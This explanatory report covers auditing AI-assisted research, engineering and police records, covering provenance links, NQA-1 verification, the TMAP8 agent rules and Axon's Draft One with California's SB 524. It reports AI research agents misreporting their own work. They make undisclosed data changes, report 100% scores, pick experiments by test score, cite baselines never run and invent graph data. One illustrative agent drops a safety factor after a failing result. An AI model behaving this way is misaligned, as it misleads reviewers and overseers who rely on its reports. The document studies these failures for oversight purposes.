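The undisclosed changes to the data could be serious. In some runs, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the test answers, so a method tested on the data as supplied could be expected to score about 80%, but two papers by The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%.

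To test for post-hoc selection, the researchers gave each system's selection step five completed experiments, then reversed the order of their test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. Scientists are supposed to choose between methods using validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores. After the reversal gave that experiment the best test score, the system chose it 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

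A second experiment tested whether an auditor could spot the faults. For each fault, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted examples by hand. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged the projects from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code:

| Result across all four faults | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
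|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The F1 score combines precision *P* (the share of flagged projects that have the fault) and recall *R* (the share of faulty projects that are flagged): F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, so the auditor learned almost nothing from the paper alone.

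Post-hoc selection is especially hard to see in a paper. Suppose a system tries 20 methods on 1,000 test examples, and each method has a true accuracy of 70%. If the methods make independent errors, the luckiest will score about 73%. A paper about that method will read as if the system had tried no others, and the final code may be identical too, but the log will contain the other 19 runs.

The auditor in this test was a language model that was given a description of the fault to look for, and human reviewers might do better or worse. Faults were probably more common in the test than they are in practice. If one paper in ten had a given fault, an auditor with the same error rates would flag about 350 of every 1,000 papers, and fewer than 80 of those would have the fault. The two systems date from 2025 and worked on one artificial task, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

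### Tests with newer systems

Later experiments with different designs and stronger models support the same conclusion. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from the final report of each of three research systems and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. Given only the report, an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.27 on claims by the researchers' own system, DiscoveryAgent. With the full record of the work, its score was 0.97.

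The auditor did less well with the records of the other two systems, partly because the evidence was hard to find. In one claim, the researchers had raised the figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in another file that the dataset summary pointed to. In another claim, the researchers had deleted a warning that the system used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

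Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find errors in a paper by DiscoveryAgent. Four had the paper and code, and only one of the 21 problems they reported matched a planted error. The other four also had the full record and an AI agent that could answer questions about it, and 14 of their 33 reports matched. The groups were very small, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the record from that of the agent. The agent also found one fault that nobody had planted, tracing some suspicious predictions to a download of test data in an earlier round. The researchers then went back to a state saved before the download and reran the work with tighter controls.

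Papers by some agents often contain faults that no one planted. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three coding agents write 39 papers each and compared every paper with its code and results files. They found mismatches in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Some of these papers reported baselines (existing methods used for comparison) that the agent had never run.

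Sometimes a paper's code is enough to confirm a problem that its text does not disclose. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a paper in which test data had leaked into training, which the text did not mention. An AI reviewer suspected the leak, and a human expert confirmed it from the code and found a second bug. But code cannot show how many other versions the researchers tried.

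### Making the claim the unit of audit

Even with a complete log, an auditor may need hours to check a claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) discusses a project in which an earlier version of The AI Scientist tried to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but computation also increased by 23%, and the resulting paper still claimed improved efficiency. The logs recorded what the system had run but did not link the claim to the measurements that contradicted it, so independent evaluators had to work through the code and logs to find the problem.

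Rasheed and colleagues therefore want agents to store a graph that runs from sources, through steps of reasoning, to individual claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts". In the efficiency case, a reader could have started from the claim and seen at once that the only evidence for it was about accuracy. As with the reasons in PROV-AGENT's records, the reasoning an agent states may not be the reasoning it used, but an auditor can check whether a source supports a claim without trusting the stated reasoning.

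Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose a broader record. They work at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. In their scheme every artifact, meaning anything an auditor might want to inspect, gets its own identifier. Drafts, datasets, figures, physical samples and single claims all count. The chain that connects an artifact to the earlier ones it came from is its *lineage*. One of their examples is a draft that reports a score of 87.4 when the experiment produced 84.7. The record would grow like this:

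1. The system stores draft 4 with an identifier and a hash.
2. A program extracts the sentence about the score and stores it as claim 23, a descendant of draft 4.
3. An *evidence binding* links claim 23 to the results of run 7 and identifies the value that the claim relies on.
4. A checking program compares the two numbers, finds 84.7, and records a failure along with its own version number.
5. A later draft corrects or drops the claim, but claim 23 and the failed check stay in the record.

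A reviewer can then search the record for every claim in the final paper that failed a check or has no evidence, instead of reading thousands of log entries. The record also keeps rejected candidates and human instructions, so the reviewer can check which negative results were dropped before the final paper and whether a later automatic step overwrote a person's correction.

Yin and colleagues store lineage and evidence separately. A sentence may come from an earlier draft without being supported by the data it mentions. The link between a claim and its evidence also has to identify the run. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes numbers that an agent made up from real numbers that it reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Someone who searched the logs for one of these real numbers would find it and might wrongly conclude that the claim was sound.

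### Four measures, and a report with 40 claims

Rasheed and colleagues define four measures of how easily others can audit a report:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source, divided by all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Claim–source links in which the source really supports the claim, divided by all such links |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses, divided by all conflicts between them |
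| Audit effort | The average time, in minutes, that an expert needs to check one claim, given its path and sources |

To calculate soundness, software scores each link from 0 to 1 according to how strongly the source implies the claim, and counts the link as sound if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold varies by field, so the soundness of two reports is comparable only if it was calculated with the same software and threshold.

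Suppose that an agent writes a report with 40 claims. It links 34 of them to one source each, and 29 of those links hold up. Then

coverage = 34 / 40 = 0.85

soundness = 29 / 34 ≈ 0.85

Only 29 of the 40 claims, or 72.5%, have a source that supports them, even though both scores look respectable. The reader has to worry about the other 11, because six have no source and five have one that doesn't support them. If the report's main conclusion is among those 11, the support for the other 29 may not matter much.

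Suppose also that the sources disagree on four points and the report mentions one of these disagreements. Contradiction transparency is then 0.25. If an expert takes an hour to check a sample of ten claims, audit effort is six minutes per claim. At that rate, checking the whole report would take about four hours.

An agent could improve some of these scores without improving the report. If it added ten good but redundant sources to claims that already had one, soundness would rise to 39 / 44, or about 0.89, but the same five claims would still be unsupported. Contradiction transparency counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never found the dissenting papers would have no conflicts to disclose. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically from the number of steps and sources in a claim's path, but this could underestimate the effort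 when a one-step path leads to a 300-page document.

Some developers have begun to measure how well claims match their evidence. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, define *claim drift* as an unresolved mismatch between an accepted claim and the sources, code or experiments behind it. In their audit, their own research system had drift rates of 3.6% to 16.7%, lower than those of three other systems. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, an auditing program that reads and runs the code behind an agent's paper to check whether the paper describes the code correctly. So far ReAgent gives a verdict only on the code repository as a whole, but its developers plan to extend it to individual claims.

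### A project that sealed its own rules

Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, built claim links into a stricter workflow for a whole project. It has five main parts:

- The team saves every change as a Git commit. To seal a stage, it publishes a list of hashes covering the protocol, sources and scripts, and from then on it records any change to them in a separate ledger.
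- Every claim and number must lead back to a source with a hash or a fixed version.
- Nobody types a reported number by hand. A script assembles the text and numbers from the sources, so that someone else can rebuild the document and compare it byte by byte.
- Automatic checks block files that break the rules. The log keeps every refusal, along with any human decision to override one.
- Whoever produced a file may not approve it, and models from different companies review each other's work.

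Zhou and Yu applied this to a study of how provincial science-funding guidelines changed over the years. The study's main claim depended on a preregistered test, for which the team had fixed the calculation and the consequence of each outcome before seeing the data. A program ran the test once, against a baseline that the operator had never read, and returned "No-Go". As the sealed rule required, the team withdrew the claim, stopped work and went back to revising the protocol.

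This case shows how sealing can help. Researchers who get an unwelcome result are often tempted to adjust the test, and here an outsider could compare the sealed rule with what the team did next. The case does not show that the withdrawn claim was false or that the workflow improves research, because Zhou and Yu have published only the verdict, not the results behind it, and had no comparison group.

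The logs also record that the checks rejected ledger entries from the role that coordinated the project, and that two scripts ran in full when someone asked only for their help text. The scripts overwrote a key, which left a sealed file permanently unreadable.

All 167 claims in the project's register were linked to evidence, but an audit of 30 randomly chosen claims found sufficient evidence for only ten. With a sample that small, the true share of claims with sufficient evidence could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. A separate program identified 398 sentences in the text that looked like claims, and only 151 of them were in the register. Coverage therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as a claim, and the author should not make that decision. Zhou and Yu deserve credit for publishing these numbers, particularly as they ran the project, designed the measures and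 settled disputes about the results themselves.

The scripted assembly remains largely untested. When Zhou and Yu took their measurements, the project had not yet registered a version of its manuscript that anyone could rebuild and compare.

### AI use as a research object

Binkyte and colleagues start from the use of AI rather than from the claims. They propose treating AI use as a *research object*, a package that keeps a study's data, code, workflow and documentation together. The package for AI use would contain their proposed minimum record for AI-assisted research, with a one-page inspection card on top.

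In one demonstration, a model drafts a literature review from notes that a person wrote after reading each paper. Under the prompt, the model may use no other source, must mark any claim the notes do not support as needing a human check, and must end with a list of claims and their source papers. The list gives an auditor a simple set of links from claims to sources, but the same model wrote both the claims and the list.

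Binkyte and colleagues illustrate the proposal with two imaginary authors who both use AI for a section on related work. The first supplies verified references and her own summaries, asks the model to organise them, checks every claim against the original papers, and keeps the record. The second asks the model for a complete section, barely reads it, adds a generic disclosure and keeps nothing. Binkyte and colleagues conclude that legitimacy depends on procedure and documentation, not on whether the author used AI.

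But the two authors differ in how carefully they worked as well as in what they kept. A third author might check everything and delete the chat, and her section would be as reliable as the first author's. A fourth might accept invented citations and keep a perfect record of doing so. The record lets a reviewer distinguish the first author from the second and spot the fourth's invented citations, but it does not make the work good.

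### Whether the records are worth the work

If an author needs five hours to link the claims in a paper to their evidence, and the links save each auditor two hours, linking saves time overall only if at least three people audit the paper. Most papers probably never get even one audit thorough enough for the links to save that much time.

Rasheed and colleagues reply that software can check each claim's links in milliseconds while the agent writes, and that errors do far more harm once other people rely on them. Their evidence for this trade-off is indirect, because it comes mainly from studies in which graphs helped agents complete tasks, not from studies of auditing. Zhou and Yu suggest that AI can take over most of the record-keeping, but they did not measure this and do not claim to have saved time. Their checks also created extra work. In the funding study, people reviewed 234 passages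 that the automatic checks had flagged, and all were false alarms. Their audit also suggests that links that take little effort to make may not save the auditor much work if most of them turn out to be inadequate.

The experiment by Queen and colleagues is more encouraging about the effort of reading. Given an hour, people with the record and the audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, compared with 0.25 for people with only the paper and code. Yin and colleagues propose a similar trial of their own format and accept that the format is worthwhile only if it reduces reviewers' work. Binkyte and colleagues have not yet tested their format with reviewers either.

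The tiered approach that Yin and colleagues describe is probably the most sensible compromise. Software can easily store identifiers and hashes for nearly everything, while only the claims that matter most, such as numerical comparisons and claims of novelty, get detailed evidence bindings. If the conclusion depends on eight of the 40 claims in the example, an expert could check those eight in 48 minutes instead of checking the whole report in four hours.

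Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code for any paper by an autonomous research system, and actively audit them. Few developers publish that much now. Of the 24 systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. A third did not state how many attempts the system made and how its developers chose among them, which readers need to know to judge post-hoc selection.

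Some logs contain unpublished findings or confidential data, so Binkyte and colleagues would give reviewers a summary and hashes, and let a trusted auditor see redacted logs. An automatic auditor that wrongly flags 30% of sound projects, as Gemini did, can help a human reviewer decide where to look, but its verdict is not enough to justify rejecting a paper. The requirement also would not affect authors who hide an agent's role, and there may be many of them, since few authors disclose even help with writing.

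## Engineering records under quality-assurance rules

Engineers who design safety-related parts of a US nuclear plant must document their calculations, have someone else check them, and keep the records, whereas researchers can mostly choose whether to link their claims to evidence. The rules for engineers are written on the assumption that a person did the original work, so an organisation that uses an AI agent has to decide who counts as that person.

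### Originators, verifiers and controlled changes

The basic requirement is in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, a federal regulation that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces. It requires people other than the original designers to check the design, for example by reviewing it, repeating the calculation by another method, or running tests. The regulation explicitly covers stress analysis.

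NQA-1, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, sets out the duties in more detail. EFCOG's *NQA-1 Comparison Matrix*, from a group of US nuclear contractors, shows the 2017 edition beside older ones. For a design analysis, such as a calculation of whether a pipe support is strong enough, the main duties are these:

- The *originator* must document the analysis in enough detail that a technically qualified person can understand it and verify the results "without recourse to the originator".
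- An independent *verifier*, who may work for the same organisation, must check the design before anyone relies on it. The record has to identify the verifier and the method.
- Anyone who changes the design must justify the change and put it through controls comparable to the original ones. Normally the groups that approved the original must also approve the change.
- The organisation's records must cover the important steps in the design process and the sources of the inputs, as well as the final documents.

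The originator's supervisor may verify the work only if the supervisor did not dictate a single approach, rule out options or set the inputs, or if nobody else in the organisation is competent to verify it. A cursory review by a supervisor does not count as verification.

Under NQA-1, an organisation that uses a computer program in an analysis can either accept the program in advance, after showing that it gives correct solutions within defined limits, or have the results independently verified each time. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, publishes a method for accepting commercial programs in advance. Accepting a language model this way would be difficult because its answers to the same prompt vary, so an engineer who uses one will probably need to have each result verified.

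### Two validation cases written with agents

TMAP8, a program from Idaho National Laboratory, simulates how tritium moves through materials. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that most planned fusion plants would use as fuel. TMAP8's developers follow the quality-assurance standard NQA-1, although fusion software does not have to comply with it. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), Bhave, Simon and colleagues describe the rules they wrote for AI-assisted work on the program and how they tried them out.

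The team used agents to develop two new *validation cases*, which in this field are simulations whose results developers compare with published experimental measurements. Verification under NQA-1 instead means checking by someone other than the originator. The team chose this kind of work because a known result makes many errors detectable, whoever made them.

The rules are in a file called AGENTS.md, which the agent receives at the start of a session. Every change must have an *issue*, an entry in the project's tracker that explains the intent, design rationale and expected impact. The commit must record how AI contributed and how much, and link to a human-readable log of the session. The team also keeps the machine-readable log. An auditor can therefore start from a commit and find both the reason for the change and the conversation that produced it. Each change must also pass all the automated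 tests and a review by an independent human. AI reviewers may help improve a change beforehand, but they don't satisfy the review requirement.

In the first case, Claude Code implemented a published model of how tritium escapes from an irradiated ceramic during heating. Defects in the ceramic trap tritium, and heat repairs the defects, which releases the tritium. The original paper was ambiguous about this release, and the agent left out the term for it, so the simulation overestimated the amount of trapped tritium. Human review and extensive testing revealed the mistake, which automated checks alone did not detect. The agent also helped calibrate the model, which reduced its error against the measurements from 23.1% to 9.2%.

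The second case concerned deuterium, another form of hydrogen, escaping from tungsten with a thin oxide layer. Nobody had published a model of these measurements, so a developer and OpenAI's Codex tried several over about 70 commits. When the developer asked the agent to read data points off a published graph, it ignored some and made up others, without expressing any doubt. The team eventually had to read the points by hand. Matching a simulation to invented measurements does not test it, so a verifier needs the original graph as well as the agent's table of numbers.

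Bhave and colleagues report that a developer with little knowledge of the particular model finished a case in about six hours with an agent, whereas a comparable case once took an experienced contributor four to five days. The comparison was not controlled, and they warn that faster writing creates more work for reviewers.

### Why the person directing the agent is the author

Under the team's rules, "the human directing the development activity is the author", no matter how much of the code the agent wrote. That person is responsible for the change, and an independent reviewer decides whether to accept it.

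Independent verification depends on this rule because NQA-1 requires the verifier to be someone other than the originator. Suppose an engineer, Nadia, tells an agent what to model and which data to use, and the agent writes the code. If the agent were the originator, Nadia could verify the code, although she would be checking her own choices. If Nadia is the originator, someone else has to verify it. The rule also prevents a team from naming one AI system as the originator and another as the verifier, which would leave no person accountable for either job. Bhave and colleagues worry that similar models may make the same mistakes when they write code and when they test it.

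Even if the agent counted as the designer and Nadia as its supervisor, her choice of the approach and inputs would normally disqualify her from verifying the design under NQA-1. A small team could still argue that she was the only competent person available, but it could not make that argument if she were treated as the author.

The Linux kernel's "Signed-off-by" line also makes a person responsible for an agent's code, but it is not evidence that anyone independently verified the code.

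### Summaries that obscured the agent's decisions

A raw session log can be very long, so reviewers need a shorter version. Bhave and colleagues observed that AI-written summaries of the logs "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making" in notable ways. They give no examples or counts, so it is unclear how often this happened or whether any missing decisions affected the results. This still matters for audits, because a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot tell that a decision is missing. The team could notice the problem because it had kept the raw logs.

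Their remedy is to add instructions to AGENTS.md telling the agent to preserve critical decisions and key prompts. They do not report testing this, and there is some reason to doubt it, since the agents sometimes neglected the file's instructions during long sessions. For the raw logs, they recommend a more reliable method, which is a script that automatically adds the log to each commit regardless of what the agent does. A script can also check that a summary exists, but it cannot easily detect whether the summary omits something important.

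In a simple test, people could mark the important decisions in a sample of raw logs, then count how many appear in summaries written with and without the new instructions.

Bhave and colleagues suggest saving space by keeping full logs of recent work and simplified or compressed versions of older logs. Compression is harmless if someone can recover the whole log. Replacing old logs with simplified versions is riskier, because an investigator might later have to rely on the kind of summary that obscured the agent's decisions.

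Other developers rely more heavily on AI-written records. *Agile V* (2026) proposes a framework for AI-assisted engineering in which a "Compliance Auditor" agent writes the audit documents, including one that explains the reasons for decisions. The paper counts this part of the framework as a success because the agent produced six types of document automatically. The engineering work also passed all 54 of its tests after some rework. Neither result establishes that the stated reasons were the real ones, and the Idaho team's experience suggests that someone should compare those reasons with the logs.

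### Electronic records for medicines

Rules for drug manufacturers put more emphasis on the history of each record. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. An electronic signature must belong to one individual, and the signed record must show that person's name, the time of signing, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval.

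These requirements would have fixed one fault in the notebook that Penkov and Shen studied, which lost the old number when someone overwrote it. But Part 11 applies to records that other drug regulations require, and it has no specific rule for AI. It does not require a company to keep a scientist's conversation with a model unless another regulation does. A signature can also show that a scientist approved a result without showing that a model proposed it.

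The European Union is planning specific rules for AI in medicine manufacturing. In July 2025, PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4* (2025) introduced a draft called Annex 22, along with revised draft rules on documentation and computerised systems. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, wrote the drafts with inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). According to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, Annex 22 would require manufacturers to define a model's purpose, manage its test data, control changes to it, monitor its performance, and provide for human review where necessary.

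The draft would keep generative AI out of critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026) notes that consultation responses suggested support for potentially allowing it. Annex 22 was still a draft in late 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

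### Responsible charge

Professional engineers in the United States put a personal seal on documents such as plans and reports. They may seal only work they did themselves or work others did under their *responsible charge*. The National Society of Professional Engineers defines this as active involvement "from conception to completion". An engineer who only reviews a finished drawing does not have responsible charge of it.

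State rules in North Carolina legally require engineers to direct the work as it develops, be able to answer questions about the decisions, and keep the calculations and related records, according to NCDOT's *Ethics Program 2026* (2026). Engineers therefore cannot meet this duty just by signing a statement accepting responsibility.

NSPE's ethics board applied the idea to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case concerns an environmental engineer who used AI to draft both a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

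The board considered the report to be under the engineer's direction and control because the review was thorough. It still faulted the engineer for giving the client's private information to the AI tool without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It found the handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had not maintained responsible charge before sealing them. The board compared using AI to supervising an intern and said the engineer should set the constraints, challenge the suggestions and understand the result.

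The ruling is not entirely consistent. The definition of responsible charge excludes review after the fact, yet the board relied mainly on such a review when it accepted that the engineer had control of the report. This may be because the engineer had also gathered the information and refined the prompts. The board argues in its discussion that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant telling the client, but concludes that engineers have no duty to do so unless their contract requires it. A seal therefore identifies who is responsible for a document but does not show whether AI drafted it. It is also not evidence of independent verification, since one engineer can both produce a document and seal it.

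### A stress calculation drafted by an agent

Suppose that Nadia works at a nuclear plant and asks an agent to check a steel bracket. The bracket sticks out from a wall and carries a pipe at its free end. If it is a solid rectangular bar, the highest bending stress is

σ = 6*FL* / (*bh*²)

where *F* is the force from the pipe, *L* the distance from the wall to the pipe, *b* the bar's width and *h* its height. With a force of 5,000 newtons, a distance of 600 mm, a width of 40 mm and a height of 60 mm, the stress is 125 megapascals (MPa). The limit is 150 MPa, so the agent reports that the bracket is strong enough.

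The session log contains an earlier attempt. The force on the pipe can jump when a valve closes, so the agent first multiplied it by 1.5. This gave 187.5 MPa, well over the limit. The agent then dropped the factor and listed "the load is static" as an assumption. A colleague called Owen has to verify the calculation, and the file should give him the following:

| Item | In this example | Does NQA-1 require it? |
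|---|---|---|
| Objective | To show that the stress stays below 150 MPa | Yes |
| Inputs and sources | The piping report, drawing and design code that supplied the numbers | Yes |
| Assumptions | The load is static, and the wall holds the bracket rigidly | Yes, with a mark on any that need checking later |
| Method | The formula, units and working | Yes, in enough detail for Owen to follow it without asking Nadia |
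| Calculation software | The program and its revision, inputs and outputs, with evidence that it works | Yes |
| Verification | Owen's name, method and findings | Yes |
| Later changes | What changed, why, and who approved it | Yes |
| Director of the agent | Nadia, as the originator | Not explicitly; the TMAP8 rules do |
| AI model | Its name and version | Unclear if the model only drafted the text and a separate program did the calculation |
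| Prompts and files | Nadia's request and the documents the agent received | Not explicitly, beyond the sources of the inputs |
| Abandoned attempts | The 187.5 MPa result and the reason for dropping the factor | Only if they count as an important step in the design |

The first seven items should be enough for Owen to repeat the check. Under guidance for suppliers to the Hanford Vit Plant, a US nuclear waste treatment plant, an analysis should likewise explain its formulas, method, inputs and assumptions well enough for a competent person to verify it. This suits AI-drafted work because an agent asked later for its reasons may make them up.

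If Owen only repeats the multiplication, he will get 125 MPa and miss the problem. Under NQA-1, a verifier who checks a result with an alternate calculation must use a different method, and must also review the inputs and whether the assumptions are appropriate. Owen should therefore ask whether the load is static, even if he never sees the session log. If the piping report gives a higher force for valve closure, he should reject the calculation.

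The log would give him a specific reason to ask. It would also show an investigator that the agent dropped the factor after getting a failed result, which the finished calculation does not reveal. The log shows that the failed result appeared in Nadia's session, but not whether she noticed it. Responsible charge would require her to explain the change, and she could not do that if she hadn't noticed.

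An audit trail like the one Part 11 requires would preserve the factor of 1.5 only if the agent had entered it in the official record. If the agent tried it in a temporary script, the trail would contain only the final version. An AI summarizing the work might also write, accurately, that the bracket passes under a static load.

The TMAP8 rules would preserve the failed attempt in the raw session log, but Owen might have to read hundreds of messages to find it. It would help him more if the file listed every run that exceeded the limit, with the reason for rejecting it and a link to its place in the log. Software that records each run could produce most of the list, but Nadia would have to give the reasons.

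## Drafts and prompts behind police reports, expert reports and court filings

Saving the drafts and prompts behind a police report or an expert's opinion can hurt the person who saves them. Opposing lawyers also receive these documents, may want to show that they are wrong, and can sometimes demand the records behind them, whereas an engineer's calculation file goes mainly to colleagues who want the answer to be right.

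### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon is the largest provider of body-worn cameras to US police departments, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Its program Draft One writes the narrative section of a police report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft five minutes later.
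2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer also chooses a length, from about 200 to 800 words.
3. The officer can add details by speaking or typing.
4. A language model turns the transcript and the added details into a narrative. It leaves a bracketed placeholder where it lacks information.
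5. The officer inserts the draft into an editor, corrects it, and types his or her name under a statement acknowledging the use of Draft One and vouching for the report's accuracy.

The model works from the transcript, not the video, so Axon advises officers to describe events aloud as they happen. It can also draw wrong inferences from what people say. *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a medical case in which an AI system recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard. The committee also cites the only randomised trial of whether AI speeds up police report writing, which found no measurable difference.

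Police departments can switch on safeguards against careless review. One adds absurd sentences to the draft, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels, and the officer must delete them before submitting the report. Another requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. But the May revision of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) states that moving words counts as changing them, so an officer with a 400-word draft could meet the 10% threshold by moving one 40-word sentence.

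### The missing drafts

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and on records from police departments that used its Draft One program. The investigation found that the program kept neither the original draft nor any later version. If an officer pasted the text into another company's records system and closed the browser tab, only the finished report remained. Nobody could tell which sentences came from the model, or whether the officer had corrected anything.

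Axon chose this design deliberately. One of its product managers told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version either. That is fair for an officer's own revisions, but a generated draft comes from a system that nobody can question in court. EFF's main worry is that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could blame the AI, and nobody could disprove it.

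The remaining logs were also hard to search. An auditor could see that a particular officer had requested a draft or signed the acknowledgement, but might have to go through officers' logs one at a time. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list their Draft One reports. But the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, because its reports contained a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon tracked which reports used the program, and exported the data for one Colorado department that was struggling with a records request.

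Axon has since fixed part of this problem. Its 2026 guide describes a report that lists Draft One use across a department. The audit trail records who requested a draft, the internet address they used, the recordings the draft was based on, and the incident type the officer entered. If a department blocks Draft One for violent crime, for example, an auditor can see whether an officer was refused a draft and then relabelled the incident to get one.

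### What California requires

California's SB 524, which the governor signed in October 2025, added California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663* to state law. Utah had passed a shorter law earlier that year, Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as SB 180. They compare as follows:

| Duty | California, SB 524 | Utah, SB 180 |
|---|---|---|
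| Notice | A fixed sentence stating that AI wrote all or part of the report, with the name of every AI program used | A disclaimer that the record contains AI-generated content |
| Signature | The officer verifies having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | The author certifies having read and reviewed the record for accuracy |
| Draft | The agency keeps the first draft for as long as the official report | None |
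| Audit trail | For the same period, the agency keeps a record of who used the AI and which footage it used, if any | None |
| Vendor's use of data | Limited mainly to the agency's purposes, court orders and improving the system | None |

The *notice* must appear on each page or within the body of the text. A defence lawyer who sees it knows there is a draft to ask for, and a department can search for it to find AI-assisted reports, but it doesn't identify the generated passages. Draft One can insert a notice automatically, though officers can delete it before they submit the report. An auditor can find deleted notices by comparing the department's list of Draft One requests with the reports that contain the notice.

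The signature makes one person responsible for the facts, but it is weaker evidence that the person checked them, because an officer can sign after a quick glance. Unlike the nuclear standard NQA-1, the California law does not require a second person to verify the work.

The *audit trail* links the report to the footage so that someone can check the narrative against what happened. The law does not require the trail to include the model's version, the instructions it received or the officer's edits.

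Summaries of California's SB 524 disagree about which drafts of an AI-assisted police report agencies must keep. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a law firm's client note, says agencies must keep all drafts and record who made edits. The enacted text requires neither. It covers only "the first draft created", defined as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The confusion probably comes from an early version of the bill, which required agencies to keep every draft. By the committee's July hearing, the bill had been narrowed to the first draft. The bill's author also described the duty as retaining "a first draft" in the press release from the Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín, *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*.

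The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, which makes it harder for a defence lawyer to treat an error in the draft as something the officer once claimed. The rule seems reasonable because the officer may have corrected the error minutes later, and it gives police less reason to fear keeping the draft.

California's law is narrower than Utah's in that it applies only to systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. An officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot may fall outside it, and the Copilot query behind the Birmingham briefing would too. Utah's law covers any police report or other law enforcement record created partly with generative AI, but the disclaimer it requires would not have preserved the Copilot query.

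### What the first draft can prove

EFF welcomed SB 524 because the retained draft would let judges and defence lawyers easily see which parts of a report an officer wrote and which the computer wrote. With Draft One, the retained draft would only partly make this possible.

Suppose that an official report contains the sentence "The driver reached for the glove box in a threatening manner." Nobody mentions this on the recording. A defence lawyer obtains the first draft and compares the two:

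| In the first draft | In the official report | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the glove box | The whole sentence | The officer added it while editing. |
| "The driver reached for the glove box." | The whole sentence | The officer added the words about a threat. |
| The whole sentence | The whole sentence | The model inferred it, or the officer supplied it before the model wrote the draft. |
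| The whole sentence | Nothing about the glove box | The officer removed it, whoever supplied it. |

The problem is in the third row, because Draft One does not store the details that officers speak or type before it generates a draft. The guide tells officers to think of these details as "an informal memo for your eyes only", and the audit trail records only that the officer supplied some. If the officer had typed "reached for glove box, threatening", the model would have worked that into the narrative, and the saved draft would make the claim look like the model's invention. The officer could then blame the AI, and the draft would seem to support that excuse.

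If the audit trail shows that the officer added nothing, the model is a much more likely source. Even then, according to the May guide, the draft can include information from other fields of the report in Axon's own records systems. The video may show whether the driver made the gesture, but not who first described it as a threat.

The gap is wider when there is no recording, since officers can generate a narrative entirely from their own spoken or typed account. California's law covers drafts made from dictation, but it requires the audit trail to identify footage only if there is any. The agency would have the model's draft and the officer's name, but not the account the draft was based on. Storing that account with the draft would solve this and take very little space.

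It's also unclear which version counts as the first draft when an officer asks for several. Draft One lets officers request a shorter or longer version, or add details and try again, before inserting the text. Axon keeps the version the officer reviewed before inserting it, but its guide does not cover what happens to versions the officer did not choose. Under the statute's definition, the earliest narrative seems to be the first draft.

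### How police and Axon responded

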